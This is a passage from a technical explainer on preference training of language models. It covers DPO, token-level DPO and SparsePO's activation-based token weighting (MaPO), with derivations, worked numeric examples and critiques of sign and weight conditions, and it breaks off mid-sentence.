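# Using a frozen reference model's activations to weight tokens in preference training

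## Preference training token by token

Preference training is a late stage of language model development in which developers adjust the model towards the responses that people prefer. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers. Developers then train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The mark may come from a human reader, another language model or a program such as a sentiment classifier.

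A preference judgement applies to a whole response. A language model writes in tokens (words and pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token in turn, so a training method has to spread one judgement over possibly hundreds of tokens. The usual methods weight every token of both responses equally. Some newer ones give tokens unequal weights, and a few of these take the weights from activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes internally at each token position. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) proposed the main example, an activation mask called MaPO, which gives a token more weight the more strongly it activates a frozen copy of the model. It is an open question how often the tokens that activate the model strongly are also the ones that are important to the preference.

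### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

In preference training, the policy is the model whose parameters change. The reference model is a copy of the starting model with its parameters frozen, and training measures the policy's changes against it. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's scores while keeping it near the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

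Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Reinforcement learning would look for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another.) This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

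$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share it, and the subtraction in the Bradley–Terry model removes it. With $y^c$ for the chosen response and $y^r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r\mid x)}\right).$$

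The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. The formula needs no reward model because the ratio between the two models' probabilities takes the place of one.

### The same loss as a sum over tokens

A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write $\rho_t(y)$ for the log-ratio at token $t$, i.e. the logarithm of the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's:

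$$\rho_t(y) = \log \pi(y_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$ is the prompt together with the tokens before position $t$.

The DPO loss is then, in the token-level form that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived,

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \rho_t(y^c) - \beta \sum_t \rho_t(y^r)\right).$$

The new form is equivalent to the original loss but shows each token's coefficient. Every coefficient has the same magnitude, $\beta$, and is positive in the chosen response and negative in the rejected one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that DPO sums the token terms, whereas ordinary language-model training averages them, and that DPO masks out none of the intermediate tokens.

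A small example fixes the arithmetic. Let $\beta$ be 0.1 and let both responses have three tokens. The chosen tokens have log-ratios of 0.5, 0.1 and -0.2, which sum to 0.4. The first of them means that the policy gives that token about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The rejected tokens have log-ratios of -0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0. The margin is

$$0.1 \times (0.4 - 0) = 0.04.$$

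Since $\sigma(0.04)$ is about 0.51, the loss is about 0.673. This is slightly below its value of 0.693 at the start of training, when the two models are identical and every log-ratio is zero. The next update depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability, which is -0.049 for each of the three chosen tokens and +0.049 for each of the three rejected tokens. The rejected token that has already lost probability (-0.3) therefore receives the same downward push as the one that has gained some (0.2).

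DPO is said to count tokens equally because it gives each token's log-probability the same coefficient, but tokens can still differ in how much they change the model. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This size is 1 for a token with probability 0.5 and only 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore have little effect on the update, whatever their coefficient.

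The loss also constrains only the difference between the two sums. If the sums in the example were -1.6 and -2.0, the margin would still be 0.04, although both responses would have become less probable than at the start. This happens in practice, and Rafailov et al. (2024) explain why. On text sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical of its output, so their log-ratios should fall as well.

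### The case against counting tokens equally

A rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. In one of the preference pairs that Dutulescu and colleagues print, the prompt asks for the total travel time of three flights, of 8, 4 and 6 hours, with a two-hour delay at each border. The answer must be in JSON, a structured data format. The chosen answer is 24. The rejected answer gives "18 hours", which correctly sums the flights but omits the delays, and adds an unrequested field. The rest of its JSON is sound, but DPO applies the same downward coefficient to the braces and quotation marks as to the number 18.

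Long mathematical solutions raise the same problem. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that an earlier method, Step-DPO, was motivated by the concern that rejecting an entire solution may also penalise the correct steps before the error. Step-DPO therefore trains only on the first incorrect step, taking the correct steps before it as given and contrasting a correct continuation with an incorrect one. This requires a person or a strong language model to locate the error first.

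DPO already spares correct content in one case, when both responses open with exactly the same tokens. Each of these tokens has the same context in both responses, so its log-ratios are equal and cancel in the subtraction. After the first difference, even identical words have different contexts, and their log-ratios no longer match.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, studied an extreme version of this situation, in which a model extracts structured records from text and the two responses differ only in a few labels or links. They classified the tokens and tracked where the gradient went during training. With DPO and related methods, a visible part of it went to punctuation and repeated field names, which they call gradient dilution. They also describe how the margin can improve while the correct label in the chosen response loses probability. Their method leaves the DPO term unweighted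 and adds a penalty on low-probability tokens in the chosen response, so its gains support their explanation of the problem but don't show that weighting tokens would fix it.

The opposing view is that training learns by itself which tokens matter. If a word appears in both chosen and rejected responses, training pushes its probability up in some examples and down in others, and over a large dataset these changes partly offset each other. If a word is typical of bad answers, training mostly pushes its probability down. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this possibility in 2024 with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level post to a management position. The trained model's log-ratios changed clearly at the altered words and hardly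 at all elsewhere, even though the training data compared only whole summaries.

That evidence is qualitative and rests on a few examples. Christopoulou and colleagues made a similar picture for a model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, and judged it less favourably. Words such as "pretty" and "weak" got high values, but so did scattered words with no obvious bearing on sentiment. Both groups agree that equal coefficients can lead to unequal log-ratios, but they disagree about whether the resulting log-ratios need correcting.

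### Token-level DPO

The first well-known attempt to bring DPO down to the level of tokens changed something other than the weights. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, had noticed that under DPO the policy drifts away from the reference model faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. Their method, TDPO, measures the drift with a KL divergence at every position and adds up the results:

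$$D(y) = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

A log-ratio concerns only the token that actually occurs in the response. Each KL term compares the two models' probabilities for every token that could have come next. The first version of TDPO subtracts the difference in drift from the DPO margin:

$$L_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t \rho_t(y^c) - \beta \sum_t \rho_t(y^r) - \beta\big[D(y^r) - D(y^c)\big]\right).$$

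Suppose that in the example above the KL terms add up to 0.06 on the chosen response and 0.16 on the rejected one. The correction is 0.1 × (0.16 − 0.06) = 0.01, and the margin shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03. Extra drift on the rejected response now raises the loss. Unfortunately, the formula also lowers the loss when the policy drifts on the chosen response. A second version therefore blocks the gradient through $D(y^c)$ and multiplies the whole correction by a factor $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in most of the experiments.

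On a dialogue dataset, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues reported an alignment accuracy of 67.3% for the second version of TDPO, 60.1% for the first version and 59.4% for DPO. The second version also gave more varied responses than DPO. Later comparisons by other groups found much less benefit. *TGDPO* (2025) reports that TDPO performs very close to DPO on three common chat benchmarks. In extraction tests by Fodeh and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.1 with either method on finding relations in scientific text. On coding clinical messages, it scored 77.9 with TDPO and 79.4 with DPO.

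Despite its name, TDPO does not distinguish between important and unimportant tokens, as Dutulescu and colleagues also observe. Every log-ratio still has the coefficient $\beta$, and all KL terms within a response have the same coefficient. Christopoulou and colleagues built their weighted loss on TDPO's loss, which has a log-ratio and a KL divergence at each position.

### What a transformer computes at each position

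Weights that depend on activations require a look inside the reference model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In GPT-2 and the Llama models, one layer changes the residual stream $h$ in two steps:

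$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(h')).$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions. Each of several attention heads computes an attention weight for the current position and for every earlier one. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the head uses them as proportions to mix vectors derived from those positions. The combined result from all heads is the attention output. The feed-forward step works on one position at a time. It widens the vector, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry and projects the result back to the original width to give the feed-forward output. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

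"Norm" stands for a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm, used in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, used in Llama, divides each entry by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean, and applies a learned scale.

Three of the four readable quantities are vectors that belong to a single position: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. *SparsePO* uses these three, from all layers. Attention weights belong to a pair of positions, one that receives information and one that supplies it, so reducing them to a single number per token requires first choosing which receiving positions to include. The vectors also need a lot of compression. GPT-2 Large, one of the models in the *SparsePO* experiments and small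 by present standards, has 36 layers and vectors of 1,280 entries, so reading the three vectors in each layer yields about 138,000 numbers per token.

Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so an activation in the middle of a response reflects only the prompt and the response up to that point. It contains no information from the other response in the pair or about which of the two is labeled "chosen".

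### Fixed rules and trained weights

Activations can be converted to token weights by a fixed formula or by trained layers. MaPO uses a fixed formula that averages and standardises the reference model's activations. The main *SparsePO* method passes the same frozen model's activations through small additional layers, which are trained together with the policy. Both methods therefore compute weights from a frozen model, but only in the second can a token's weight change during training.

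A fixed rule applied to a frozen model gives a response the same weights throughout training, so developers can compute the weights once, store them and inspect them before training starts. A trained mask changes along with the policy, and the preference labels shape it because the gradient of the preference loss also flows through the mask. Because the weights are part of the loss, training can teach the mask to identify the tokens that matter, but it can also lower the loss by changing the weights in other ways.

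A fixed rule can still use the labels if its inputs include them. For example, GAW-PO computes its weights once, before training, from gradients that involve the chosen response. MaPO's inputs do not include the labels, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on every pair in the dataset would not change any of its weights.

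## Where a token weight enters the training loss

The most direct way to weight tokens unequally is to multiply each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss by its own weight. Christopoulou and colleagues derive such a loss indirectly. They weight the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model, find the best policy under that penalty, and work back to a loss, much as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO. This derivation imposes conditions on the weights. Unexpectedly, it also implies that the policy should stay closer to the reference model at tokens with large weights. The derivation appeared in the October 2024 version of *SparsePO*, which was revised a year later.

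### A weighted penalty at each position

Let $s$ be the prompt together with the tokens written so far, and $z$ a possible next token. TDPO uses three quantities from reinforcement learning. $Q(s,z)$ is the expected total reward if $z$ comes next and the reference model writes the rest. $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,z)$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. The advantage $A(s,z) = Q(s,z) - V(s)$ measures how much better $z$ is than the reference model's average choice.

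For every context in the data, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution with the highest expected advantage, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. *SparsePO* multiplies that penalty by a weight $m(s)$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A(s,z)\big] - \beta\, m(s)\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The KL divergence is itself an average over $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the two terms fit inside one expectation. Taking $\beta m(s)$ outside gives

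$$\beta\, m(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,z)/(\beta m(s))}}{\pi(z\mid s)}\right] - V(s).$$

Dividing the numerator by its sum over all tokens, $Z(s)$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,z)}{\beta\, m(s)}\right).$$

The objective now equals $-\beta m(s)\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus terms that do not involve $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

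The weight is in the denominator of the exponent. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, their $Q$ values differ by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With a weight of 1, the best policy gives the better token a probability of 73%. A weight of 0.5 raises this to 88%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to 99.995%.

### From the best policy to a loss

A preference label compares whole responses, so the derivation needs a link between advantages and the reward of a response. Zeng and colleagues supplied one. Each token's advantage is the change that the token makes to the expected total reward. Added up over a response, these changes equal its actual reward minus the reward expected at the start, $V(x)$. Both responses have the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

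$$p(y^c \text{ beats } y^r) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A(s_t^c, y_t^c) - \sum_t A(s_t^r, y_t^r)\Big).$$

Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,z) = \beta\, m(s) \log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)} + \beta\, m(s)\log Z(s).$$

To get the advantage, subtract the average of this expression under the reference model. The term with $Z(s)$ is the same for every $z$ and drops out, which leaves

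$$A(s,z) = \beta\, m(s)\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)} - \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(z'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z'\mid s)}\right]\right).$$

The remaining expectation is minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. Write $K_t$ for $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at position $t$ and $m_t$ for the weight there. The loss is then

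$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t m_t\big[\rho_t(y^c) + K_t(y^c)\big] - \beta\sum_t m_t\big[\rho_t(y^r) + K_t(y^r)\big]\Big).$$

One weight multiplies both the log-ratio and the KL term. If every weight is 1, this is the first version of TDPO.

### The sign of the KL term

The 2024 text of *SparsePO* has a different loss. At the last step, Christopoulou and colleagues replace the expectation under the reference model with $\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, an expectation under the policy. The advantage then contains minus $\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ instead of plus $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Zeng and colleagues derived the plus sign for the unweighted case. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) restates that result in the same form.

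A two-token example confirms the plus sign. By definition, the advantage averages to zero under the reference model. Suppose the two tokens have reference probabilities of 0.5 each and policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta$ and $m$ are both 1. The log-ratios are 0.470 and -0.916, and $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is 0.223. Adding this KL gives advantages of 0.693 and -0.693, which average to zero. Subtracting $\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.193, instead gives 0.277 and -1.109, which average to -0.416.

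The direction of the divergence makes little difference while the policy is still close to the reference model, because both directions then give nearly the same value. The sign matters from the start, because the printed loss falls as the policy drifts on the rejected response, even though TDPO was meant to curb that drift, and rises as the policy drifts on the chosen one. The printed loss may well train a good model, but it doesn't follow from the objective.

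The main text and the appendix of the 2024 version have the same sign and direction, so this is more than a misprint in one line. The code for that version was to be released only upon acceptance, and readers cannot tell from the formulas alone which sign the experiments used.

### What the derivation requires of the weight

Christopoulou and colleagues state that $m$ lies between 0 and 1, exceeds a small positive bound $\epsilon$, and depends only on the reference model and earlier tokens.

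The lower bound, $m > 0$, matters most because the solution divides by $m$ and relies on $-\beta m\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ being greatest when the divergence is zero. If the weight is 0, there is no penalty, and the best policy puts all its probability on the token with the highest $Q$. If the weight is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for leaving the reference model. The best policy again chooses a single token, but now favours tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. Neither case leads to the loss above. The learned mask in *SparsePO* violates this condition by design, since it ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero so that many weights will be exactly 0. MaPO's formula, as printed, does not guarantee positive weights either.

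No step uses the weight's upper bound of 1. The weight and $\beta$ appear only as a product, so doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The bound only makes $\beta$ the strongest penalty any token can receive.

The weight must not depend on the current token, for two reasons. First, if it did, we could not move it outside the expectation over $z$ in the objective, and the normalising constant would enter each token's exponent divided by a different weight, with no general formula for its value. Second, the term $\beta m \log Z$ would differ between tokens, so it would not cancel in the subtraction that produces the advantage. Christopoulou and colleagues invoke the condition at this second step. Their notation does not consistently follow it, since the loss in the main text makes the weight a function of the current token, while the appendix makes it a function of the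 earlier ones.

*TGDPO* takes a different approach because its weight depends on the current token. It divides the reward by a positive weight $f$ and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The exponent in the optimal policy is then the token's reward divided by $\beta f$, and the log-ratio again gets the coefficient $\beta f$. This leaves an extra term, $\beta f \log Z$, which varies from token to token, and removing it requires a separate theoretical result.

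The weight has to come from the reference model because the derivation varies the policy while holding $m$ fixed. If the weight depended on the policy, training could reduce the policy's penalty by changing the weight. The layers of a learned mask do change during training, so the derivation applies separately to each setting of those layers and does not determine which setting is best.

### Shared and separate masks

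The derivation produces one weight per token, but Christopoulou and colleagues also allow two, $m_u$ for the log-ratio and $m_d$ for the KL term. MaPO uses the same mask for both terms, while they tried the learned mask both as one shared mask and as two separate masks.

Separate masks make the loss more flexible. Setting every $m_u$ to 1 and every $m_d$ to 0 gives DPO, and varying $m_u$ while keeping $m_d$ at 0 gives DPO with weighted log-ratios. But separate masks lose the connection to the objective. The average of $\beta(m_u\rho + m_d K)$ under the reference model is $\beta(m_d - m_u)K$, which is zero only if the weights are equal or the policy still matches the reference model. With unequal weights, $\beta(m_u\rho + m_d K)$ is no longer an advantage, so the link to the Bradley–Terry model fails.

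With two masks, one part of the loss can also unintentionally outweigh the other. In the film-review experiments with separate learned masks, low values of $\beta$ led to many zeros in the log-ratio mask and few in the KL mask. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that the KL terms then dominated the loss.

### The effect on the gradient

The three-token example from DPO, in which $\beta$ was 0.1, shows what the weights do. Give the chosen tokens weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the rejected tokens 1, 0 and 0.5. Without the KL terms, the weighted sums of the log-ratios are

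$$1(0.5) + 0.5(0.1) + 0(-0.2) = 0.55, \qquad 1(-0.3) + 0(0.2) + 0.5(0.1) = -0.25,$$

and the margin is $0.1 \times (0.55 + 0.25) = 0.08$, twice the unweighted value of 0.04. The loss falls from 0.673 to 0.654.

The margin rose even though the policy did not change, because the weights removed a chosen token that had lost probability and a rejected token that had gained some. A wider margin under a mask is therefore not evidence of a better policy. If the mask is trainable, training pushes the weights toward a wider margin, because the loss falls when the weight grows on a chosen token with a positive log-ratio or on a rejected token with a negative one.

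The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's log-probability is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,m_t \ \text{ (chosen)}, \qquad +\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,m_t \ \text{ (rejected)},$$

where $M$ is the margin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, obtain the same form for a loss without KL terms, with weights taken from the model's attention. In the example, $\sigma(-M)$ is 0.48, and the tokens fare as follows:

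| Token | Log-ratio | Weight | Derivative, DPO | Derivative, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1 | 0.5 | 1 | -0.049 | -0.048 |
| Chosen 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | -0.049 | -0.024 |
| Chosen 3 | -0.2 | 0 | -0.049 | 0 |
| Rejected 1 | -0.3 | 1 | +0.049 | +0.048 |
| Rejected 2 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.049 | 0 |
| Rejected 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.049 | +0.024 |

A weight of 1 leaves the loss's direct effect on a token almost the same as under DPO. A weight of 0 removes that direct effect, but the token's probability can still change because all tokens share the model's parameters, so an update for one token affects others.

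A negative weight reverses training's effect on a token's probability. If the second chosen token had a weight of -0.5, the margin would be 0.07 and the derivative for that token would be +0.024. Training would then lower the probability of a token in the response people preferred. It would raise the probability of a negatively weighted token in a rejected response.

The weights in the example average 0.5, so they also halve the total push. Huang and colleagues prevent this by scaling the weights to an average of 1 within each response. *SparsePO* does not scale its weights this way, so some of its difference from DPO at the same $\beta$ may come from a weaker total push.

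A shared mask also weights the KL terms. Suppose $K_t$ is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on the chosen tokens and 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04 on the rejected ones. The weighted sums are 0.02 and 0.10, a difference of 0.08. The derived loss subtracts $0.1 \times 0.08 = 0.008$ from the margin, which lowers it from 0.080 to 0.072. The printed sign adds 0.008 instead, which gives 0.088 if the two directions of the divergence are treated as equal.

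The KL terms also change how the gradient evolves during training. Under DPO, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores shrinks as the policy becomes certain of a chosen token. In the derived loss, adding $K_t$ cancels the part that shrinks, so the bracket's gradient keeps a total size of $2(1-p_{\text{ref}})$ however certain the policy becomes, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the token. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the KL term on the chosen response speeds up training in this way, and they blocked its gradient for stability. The *SparsePO* formulas do not block it.

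### Why a heavily weighted token stays closer to the reference model

A mask that works as intended gives its largest weights to the tokens the preference depends on. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, the policy should move least at those tokens for a given difference in $Q$. This is puzzling, because training is meant to change the model's behaviour there.

In the derivation, a token's weight sets the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. The preference probability depends on the unweighted advantages, so the weight enters the loss only to convert the policy's movement back into an advantage. At half the weight, the policy moves about twice as far for the same advantage, and the loss counts each unit of movement half as much. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, any positive mask would therefore reproduce the same preference probabilities, and the choice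 of mask would affect only where the policy moves.

Christopoulou and colleagues hope that this will make responses more varied, since only a handful of important tokens would have to stay typical of the reference model. The formula supports this only at positions where the next token makes no difference to the reward, because $Q$ is then the same for every token and $\pi^*$ equals the reference model whatever the weight. Where $Q$ differs, a small weight magnifies the difference, even a spurious one. In the two-token example above, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 raised the probability of the token with the higher $Q$ from 73% to 99.995%, which reduces variety.

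In describing the experiments, they also say that zeros in the KL mask restrict how many tokens may diverge, whereas in the objective a zero lifts the restriction on that token. Their evidence is that higher values of $\beta$ led to both more zeros and less divergence. But a higher $\beta$ strengthens the penalty on all the remaining tokens, so the observation does not show what effect the zeros had.

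Huang and colleagues offer a better defence, which they call a "locally adaptive trust region". They argue that important tokens dominate the reward implied by the loss, so a policy is most likely to exploit errors in that reward at those tokens, and a stricter penalty there balances the stronger incentive. This defence presupposes an accurate mask. It works if the weights are proportional to the real differences in $Q$. For example, a difference of 0.2 with a weight of 1 gives the same exponent as a difference of 0.1 with a weight of 0.5, so the policy moves equally far in both places. If the mask gives a small weight to a very important token, the objective weakens the penalty where it is most needed.

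The derivation by Huang and colleagues is also less exact than that of *SparsePO*. They apply the weighted penalty to whole responses, and the best policy then has no closed formula. *SparsePO* gets one by treating each position separately and assuming that the reference model writes the rest. Huang and colleagues do prove a bound on the distance between the true optimum and the policy in their derivation, but it is far too loose to be useful for weights like theirs. Their responses average roughly 270 tokens, and the largest weight in a response is typically about 33 times the mean. With these values, the bound guarantees something only if no log-ratio exceeds about 0.00003.

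*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses another weighting method, which leads to the opposite expectation. It treats the total KL divergence as fixed and argues that DPO uses part of it on unimportant tokens, while weighting leaves nearly all of it for the important ones, which can then move further. The proof asserts, without deriving it, that the part used on unimportant tokens shrinks to about zero, and shared parameters make such a complete reduction unlikely. Still, the argument fits the gradient, which pushes hardest on the tokens with the largest weights.

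One of the two expectations describes the optimum, and the other describes the path that training takes. Suppose that two tokens have weights of 1 and 0.5 and that fitting the data requires their weighted log-ratios to add up to 1. If both tokens have the same advantage and we ignore the KL terms, the optimal log-ratios are 0.5 for the first token and 1 for the second. But a label on the whole response fixes only the weighted sum. If training can change each token's log-probability independently and equally easily, gradient descent from zero moves the log-ratios in proportion to the weights and stops at 0.8 and 0.4, which also satisfy the requirement. The more heavily weighted token therefore moves further than the other, although at the optimum it would move less.

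Only more data showing how much each token contributes in the same context could correct this, and long contexts seldom recur across preference pairs. Nguyen and colleagues make a related criticism, that TDPO and similar methods redistribute a response-level signal over the tokens without enforcing the best choice at each position. Their alternative, TBPO, assumes that the better response is better at every step, because it applies the label at every position and treats each token of the chosen response as better than the token at the same position in the rejected one.

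## Turning a frozen model's activations into one weight per token

The weighted loss works with any list of token weights, provided that they meet the conditions in the derivation. MaPO's fixed formula is simple, but the version printed in 2024 breaks these conditions in ways that change what the loss measures. (Other methods share the name MaPO, including one for image generators that has no reference model at all.)

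### The procedure

MaPO reads a vector at several places in the network, here called recording sites. Each layer has three: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, therefore has 108 sites. The reference model runs once over the prompt and the response. At every site $g$ and response token $t$, MaPO averages the $d$ entries of the vector $a_{g,t}$:

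$$\bar a_{g,t} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_{g,t,i}.$$

Next, it standardises these averages over the response. With $\mu_g$ and $s_g$ for the mean and standard deviation of $\bar a_{g,t}$ over all response tokens,

$$z_{g,t} = \frac{\bar a_{g,t} - \mu_g}{s_g}.$$

The token's weight is the average over all $G$ sites:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} z_{g,t}.$$

In GPT-2 Large, this reduces about 138,000 numbers per token to 108 averages and then to one weight. Standardising puts the sites on a common scale. Without it, the weight would depend mostly on the sites with the largest numbers, which are often in the later layers of the residual stream, where the additions of all earlier layers have accumulated.

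```
for each response y to a prompt x:
    run the reference model on x followed by y
    for each recording site g:
        for each token t in y:
            a[g, t] = average of the entries of the vector at (g, t)
        z[g, :] = (a[g, :] - mean(a[g, :])) / std(a[g, :])
    m = average of z over all sites
    multiply both the log-ratio and the KL term of token t by m[t]
```

The weights matter only during training, and the finished policy generates text without them.

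Christopoulou and colleagues leave some details open to interpretation. They define the vector as the output of an "activation function", which usually means the non-linear function inside the feed-forward step, but then list the outputs of feed-forward layers, attention layers and residual connections. Each GPT-2 layer adds to the residual stream twice, so a programmer could reasonably record it once or twice per layer.

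### A worked example

In a simplified example, the response "The film was dull ." has five tokens, and MaPO records only one attention output and one feed-forward output. The attention averages are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.276. The feed-forward averages are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.167.

| Token | Attention, standardised | Feed-forward, standardised | Weight |
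|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.81 | -1.20 | 0.31 |
| film | -0.73 | 0 | -0.36 |
| was | -1.09 | -0.60 | -0.84 |
| dull | 0 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Dull" gets the largest weight, entirely because of the feed-forward site. "The" is even further above average at the attention site, but the feed-forward site offsets most of that. The full stop is average at both sites, so its weight is 0. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic and are not evidence that real activations would give words like "dull" large weights.

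The standard deviation here divides by the number of tokens, as NumPy does by default. PyTorch divides by one less than that, which would lower the weight of "dull" to 0.80. The difference shrinks to half a percent in a response of 100 tokens. A response with a single token has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula divides by zero and the code needs a special rule.

### Negative weights

Standardised values sum to zero, and so does an average of several standardised lists. Some weights must therefore be negative unless all of them are 0. The derivation requires positive weights, so MaPO's printed formula breaks this condition in practically every response.

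Suppose "The film was dull ." is the rejected response and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, the KL terms have no gradient, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability is 0.05 times the token's weight. The derivative is +0.045 for "dull" and -0.042 for "was", so training lowers the probability of "dull", as it should, but raises that of "was" almost as strongly. If the same sentence were the chosen response, training would raise the probability of "dull" and lower those of "film" and "was".

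The zero sum also changes what the loss compares. Write $\bar\rho$ for the average log-ratio in a response. Because the weights sum to zero, subtracting the same number from every log-ratio makes no difference:

$$\sum_t m_t\,\rho_t = \sum_t m_t\,(\rho_t - \bar\rho).$$

Suppose the policy makes every token of a five-token chosen response 10% more probable than the reference model does, and every token of a five-token rejected response 10% less probable. DPO's margin rises from 0 to 0.10, but the log-ratio part of MaPO's margin stays at 0. That part grows only if the policy favours strongly activated tokens over weakly activated ones in the chosen response, or does the reverse in the rejected response. MaPO's loss therefore no longer rewards the policy for making the chosen response as a whole more probable.

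TDPO added the KL terms to DPO to limit overall drift. With the mask, they similarly no longer do this, because equal drift at every position cancels out.

MaPO's weights sum to zero in every response, so longer responses don't get more total weight. In DPO they do, which can make length itself affect training. Positive weights scaled to a fixed total would also prevent this, without reversing the push on any token.

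### The size of the weights

MaPO's weights can also exceed the upper bound of 1. In a response of $T$ tokens, a standardised value can be as large as $\sqrt{T-1}$, which is 2 for five tokens and about 10 for a hundred. No step of the derivation uses the bound, so exceeding it is harmless in itself, but the typical size of the weights matters because they multiply $\beta$.

That size depends on how far the sites agree. If $r$ is the average correlation between two different sites, the weights in a response have a standard deviation of

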